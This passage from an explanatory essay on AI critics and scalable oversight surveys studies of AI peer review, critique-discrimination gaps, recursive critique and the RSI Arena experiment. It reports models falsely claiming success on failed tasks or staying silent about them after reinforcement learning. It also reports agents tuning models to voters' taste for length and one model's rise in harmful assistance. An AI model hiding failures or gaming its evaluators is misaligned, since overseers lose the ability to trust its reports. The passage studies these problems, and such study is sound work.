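The AI reviews written without web search were also more accurate than the human reviews. EconoTimes reports that, in a check of claims against the manuscripts, 57 of 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%) found an error, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviewers. Claude's reviews did better on both judged quality and accuracy, whereas CriticGPT had been more thorough than human code reviewers but had made more false claims.

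The judges behind these figures had limited information. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could not tell whether a confident criticism was true. GPT-5.5 made its main comparison from the two reviews alone, although *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs when it also had the manuscript. The manuscripts were real drafts with no planted errors, so nobody had a list of their faults, and the study can't show what share of the real flaws each reviewer missed.

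*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) raises further objections. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. A language model also drew up the list of topics for judging the reviews, which matters because GPT-5.5 considered only topics on that list. Erz still accepts that language models review papers very well, and uses them on drafts.

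King and Worthington did not measure whether authors wrote better papers after reading the AI's comments, or test whether AI should decide what journals publish. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, takes the results as evidence that AI can do the part of peer review that helps authors, but argues that an accountable editor should still decide what to publish.

Two other comparisons from 2026, both cited by King and Worthington, had opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The Harvard result may therefore depend on the model and the instructions it received. The model was also criticising other people's work, which is easier to judge impartially than its own.

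### When experts disagree

Experts are also an unreliable standard, which strengthens the case for replacing them. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4's comments on papers overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments did with each other. Scores from a later system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agreed with each other.

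Matching the overlap between human reviewers is a low bar if they barely agree. Suppose two experts each name ten faults in a paper and have three in common. A model that names ten faults, including three of the first expert's, reaches the same overlap whether its other seven points are insights or mistakes. Ratings by the people who receive the reviews are more informative. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers, and authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors.

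Some disagreement is also useful. In the example, the two experts give the author 17 different points to consider. If one model reviewed every paper, authors might lose some of that variety. King and Worthington discuss this concern but do not test it.

Labelers can disagree about critiques as much as they do about answers. Saunders and colleagues found that labelers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, no more often than on which of two answers was better. CriticGPT's contractors did agree more about critiques, but only when they had a description of a known bug. Labelers judging summaries have no such description to check against, so for summaries the Saunders result is evidence against the premise that help is easier to judge than the answer.

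### Flaws a model detects but does not name

A model may give an answer a low score without being able to write down what is wrong with it, so its critiques can leave out problems it detects. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared how well the same model could generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them.

They put the three on one scale by extending the test in which people used critiques to choose between two of the model's answers. With this procedure, called best-of-two sampling, the team measures:

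- G, the average quality of a single answer;
- D, the average quality when the model's own flaw detector picks the better of the two;
- C, the average quality when a person picks the better of the two by judging how serious the model's critique of each one is.

The gaps are the differences between these figures:

GD gap = D − G

GC gap = C − G

CD gap = D − C

A positive GD gap means the model can detect its own poor answers. A positive GC gap means its critiques help a person choose a better answer. A positive CD gap means the detector chooses better than a person with the critiques does, which suggests that the critiques leave out some of what the model has learned.

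One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats a single answer from the same model. Even a perfect chooser scores only 75%. Half the time it picks the answer it is compared with, which counts as half a win, and the other half it picks a better one, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. A random choice scores 50%, so if the detector scored 65% and a person with critiques scored 60%, the GD gap would be 15 points, the GC gap 10 and the CD gap 5.

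The GD and GC gaps were positive on every task the model could do at all. The CD gap varied by task, as the table shows. In the last three tasks, a program with the right answers replaced the person.

| Task | What a critique has to name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A fault in the summary | Positive |
| Satisfying a logical formula | A clause that the proposed values do not satisfy | Positive |
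| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Answering questions about a passage | A wrong answer and the right one | Negative |

The gap can be negative because critiquing has an advantage over detecting. The model can offer a criticism it has little confidence in, and the person or program checking the criticism rejects it if it is false. The detector gets no such check. Saunders and colleagues call this an advantage of keeping a human in the loop.

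The positive gap for summaries may overstate how many faults the model can detect but does not state. The detector might predict a fault from the writing style of a particular labeler whose summaries tend to have faults, without finding one in the summary it is judging.

Larger models did not clearly close the CD gap. They wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Labelers found no fault in more than 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. But larger models also got better at detecting flaws, and the gap for summaries stayed about the same at every size. It may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on questions about a passage.

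A positive CD gap is a bigger problem for amplification than for substitution, because an evaluator who reads critiques never learns about the faults the model left out, while a developer who trains on the detector's verdicts benefits from all of its knowledge. But nobody can check a verdict that comes without a reason. The score looks the same whether the detector is responding to a real error or to a labeler's writing style.

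### Errors that the critic shares

A model's critiques and verdicts don't help with an error that the model believes is correct. Suppose a model gets 100 answers wrong and a critic normally misses one error in five. If the misses are unrelated to why the model made the errors, 20 errors get through. If the critic shares the false belief behind half of the errors, it misses all 50 of those and 10 of the others, so 60 get through. A critic that is a copy of the model shares all of its false beliefs.

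In their work on recursive self-critiquing, Wen and colleagues tested how models handle their own wrong answers. Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B each read two of their own earlier answers to a question, criticised them and gave a final answer. The team used questions that each model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, but less than 70% of the time.

| Earlier answers the model read | Gemma 2 9B right | Qwen2.5 14B right |
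|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

When both earlier answers were wrong, Qwen almost never gave a correct final answer, although it could sometimes answer these questions correctly. It seems to have treated agreement between its answers as confirmation. Further layers of criticism did not help, and accuracy in these cases stayed below 5% for both models. When one earlier answer was right and the other wrong, Qwen chose correctly only slightly more than half the time.

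Using a different model to check the work is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't remove every shared preference. Lu and colleagues found that models gained most from checking the answers of another model family, and King and Worthington chose GPT-5.5 to judge Claude's reviews so that no model judged its own developer's work. But King and Worthington also cite research showing that AI models can prefer text written by other AI models, and warn that overall scores can be too high for reviews that are fluent but generic.

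The team tested for the first problem by having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, even when the team compared only reviews of similar length. Together with the editors' verdicts, this makes it unlikely that a taste for AI prose explains the whole result. But these controls required human reviews to rewrite and human judges to compare with. A developer who uses only AI labels has neither, and would have to collect some human judgements to find out whether the rater favours a familiar style.

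### Whether a model still reports its failures after training

A model can also detect that it has failed and not report it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects failure disclosure, meaning a model's report that its attempt did not succeed. In their main task, Countdown, a model must use arithmetic to combine four numbers into a target, using each number exactly once. A program can determine with certainty which attempts failed.

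The team first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve these problems and to report failure. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and repeated it 20 times with different random seeds. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems and reported between 26% and 90% of their failures.

Reinforcement learning had no consistent effect on how often the model admitted its failures. The average admission rate fell only from 68% to 63%, and ten of the 20 runs ended above the starting rate. The reward did not depend on admitting failure, so small accidents of training decided the outcome. Admission rates ranged from 19% to 85% across runs that used the same seed and data and differed only in how the computer divided up its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors. In the 20 main runs, the model falsely claimed success in 9%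 to 28% of its failures.

The same instability appeared with a harmless phrase. After reinforcement learning, a model that had learned to use "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when did so anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. But when a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of reinforcement learning. So the instability comes from leaving a behaviour unspecified, and isn't specific to admissions of failure.

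The experiment also separates not reporting a failure from not noticing it. Models nearly always reached a point in their answer where they could have reported failure, but differed in whether they did. Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Telling the model that its attempt was wrong did not increase consistency further. However, Feng and colleagues caution that this does not show whether a silent model had recognised its error.

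Developers can reduce the variation by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting version, but only on failed attempts in the correct format. When the team did this with the small model, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 19 percentage points to 9, though the model solved somewhat fewer problems. In 19 pairs of runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced false claims of success from 27% of failures to 14%, and the model solved slightly more problems. A developer can also reward admissions directly, but that only works while the model still makes some.

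These were small models on artificial tasks, and smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread. A critic that is rewarded for naming faults should be more stable, since its training specifies that behaviour. The risk is greater for a developer who trains a model to solve problems and expects it to keep criticising itself as well as before. Accuracy scores would not show that its self-criticism had got worse.

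### Who chooses the standard

Even a critic that found and reported every fault would need a definition of a fault. In the Harvard study, people supplied that definition through the rapidPeer guidelines, under which reviewers were to be comprehensive and useful to the author, and not to concentrate on whether a paper suited a particular journal. The results therefore measure how well Claude met a standard of helpfulness to authors. A journal that wanted to select the most important papers would need a different standard.

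*AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), draws a similar distinction. AI reviewers are best at finding inconsistencies that anyone could verify, such as a number in a table that differs from the text. They are worse at judging whether research is new or significant, and their judgements on this can border on flattery.

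A standard also changes the work that people produce. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that authors respond to the checks a review tool applies. If it rewards preregistration (publishing a study plan in advance) and robustness tests, authors will put more effort into those and less into theory or exploratory work. Training a model on AI critiques creates the same pressure more directly, since reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever the critic rewards.

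A capable model could predict what most people would want, but a standard based on that prediction would be only as good as the model's evidence about people. DeepSeek's reward model, for example, learned from preference labels and known answers how to write principles suited to each prompt. When people's views change or a new kind of request appears, someone has to supply new evidence.

Sometimes a critic has no single standard to predict. Saunders and colleagues point out that on subjective tasks, where evaluators want different things, any answer may draw criticism, so someone has to decide whose objections count. They also suggest that a good critic could help by listing the possible objections and letting each person rank the ones that matter to them. People would then spend less effort searching for faults, but they would still make the choice. Anthropic's Constitutional AI put the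 same kind of choice into a few sentences of principles written by researchers.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is hard to judge, a second critic could criticise it, and a third could criticise the second. People could then supervise work far beyond their own ability by judging only the last critique, provided each critique is easier to judge than what it criticises. Wen and colleagues first tested this with people alone, using the same 32 annotators who later judged AI answers.

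At the first level, an annotator answered a multiple-choice question. At the second, another annotator read two such answers, criticised them and gave a final answer. At the third, another read the two answers and two critiques of them, then gave a final answer. Each task had 64 questions. The last two columns show majority votes among answers or critiques, adjusted to take about as much total work as one critique of critiques.

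| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| English exam | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

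Accuracy rose at every level, and annotators took about the same time or less. A fourth level, tested on two tasks, raised accuracy again, to 93.8% for mathematics and 67.2% for English. But much of the increase comes from pooling several people's work. In mathematics, a vote among separate answers already reached 81.8%. The third level's lead over a vote among critiques was about two and a half correct answers out of 64 in mathematics, and fewer than two in every other task.

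The experiment also can't show that criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer. People at later levels saw all the earlier analysis, so the third-level annotator had four pieces of work to read and the second-level annotator had two. The later annotators may have done better because they had more information. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed another group who read four independent answers and then chose. If that group had done as well as the third-level annotators, the layers of critique would have added nothing.

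When the annotators judged AI answers, adding critiques of the critiques lowered their accuracy in three of four settings. In the fourth, English with the larger Qwen model, accuracy was 67.2% with AI answers alone, fell to 64.1% with critiques, and rose to 71.9% with critiques of those critiques. With 64 questions per setting, changes of this size could easily be due to chance, and they don't support a rule that each layer makes judging easier.

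Models did worst by themselves, and on most tests their critiques and higher-order critiques did not reliably beat their first answers. On the harder mathematics questions, Qwen2.5 14B scored 31.7% on its first answers and 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% over three levels of criticism. This small gain is doubtful, because the team had selected questions on which the model's first answers scored poorly, and scores selected for being low tend to rise on a second attempt. These models are old and stronger ones might do better, but copies of one model have the same knowledge at every level, unlike the people in the experiment, who brought different knowledge to each.

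According to Saunders and colleagues, recursion can also fail when two questions depend on each other and neither is easier to judge. For example, to evaluate a plan for solving climate change, a person may need help with hard economic questions, and those may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

### What human votes added in RSI Arena

People can also supply feedback at the end of the process and leave everything else to AI. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents six days to turn the same base model into a useful assistant. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the final version. Members of the public then put questions to two anonymous models at a time and voted for the better answer. In October 2026, each agent received the votes from its own model's 213 to 276 comparisons, along with the full answers, and had three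 more days to improve the model.

The team measured progress against a version of the base model that its developer, NVIDIA, had trained. After adjusting for answer length and formatting, eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap in human ratings. The median gain was 28 points, and a model with a 28-point lead wins about 54% of the time. Agents used the votes to find real problems, including incomplete answers, unnecessary refusals and repetition.

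The agents also learned what voters liked. In the first stage, the longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and trained its model to write longer answers. Another chose between training versions using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, matched voters' choices about as well as answer length did. The model with the largest gain, 172 points, went from a typical answer of 61 tokens to one of 508. It had previously written many very short answers, so some of the extra length was probably useful. Another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed almost the same length.

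Benchmark scores barely changed, and their changes had no clear relation to changes in human ratings. One model gained 68 points with voters while its score on a test of harmful assistance, where lower is safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions did not mention safety, and voters comparing answers to their own questions would rarely have seen the problem.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the votes, because the agents also had more time and computing power, and no agent continued without feedback for comparison. An AI judge might have supplied much of the same signal, including the preference for length. In the first stage, the ranking of the ten models on WildBench, a test that a language model scores, almost matched the ranking by human voters, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.79 in the second stage. The researchers needed the human votes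 to measure this agreement.

### What the developers say they want

Researchers at the leading laboratories have mostly described their aim as better human supervision. Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, present critiques as a form of "AI-assisted human feedback". They propose next to train models on assisted human evaluations, and then to train assistants that help people train other assistants. A person still supplies the judgement at each stage, even if, as OpenAI hoped, that person only expresses preferences.

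Bai and colleagues at Anthropic removed human harmlessness labels and expected that developers could eventually do without helpfulness labels too. But they wrote that their long-term goal was to make human supervision more effective, not to remove it entirely. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind call human feedback critical for aligning AI with human values. They aim for complementarity, in which people and AI together judge better than either could alone.

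Complementarity is a reason to involve people only while they add something. If an AI rater became more accurate than people even on the cases it was least sure about, there would be no reason to route any cases to people. The argument for human values, however, doesn't depend on people being better at finding faults, since a person who misses every bug in a program can still say what the program is for.

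None of these aims specifies how much human judgement is enough. Huang and colleagues, whose experiment had about 1,300 accepted votes in each stage, also leave this question open. They ask when AI agents should seek human input, and how developers can keep automated evaluators in line with what users want over repeated rounds of training.
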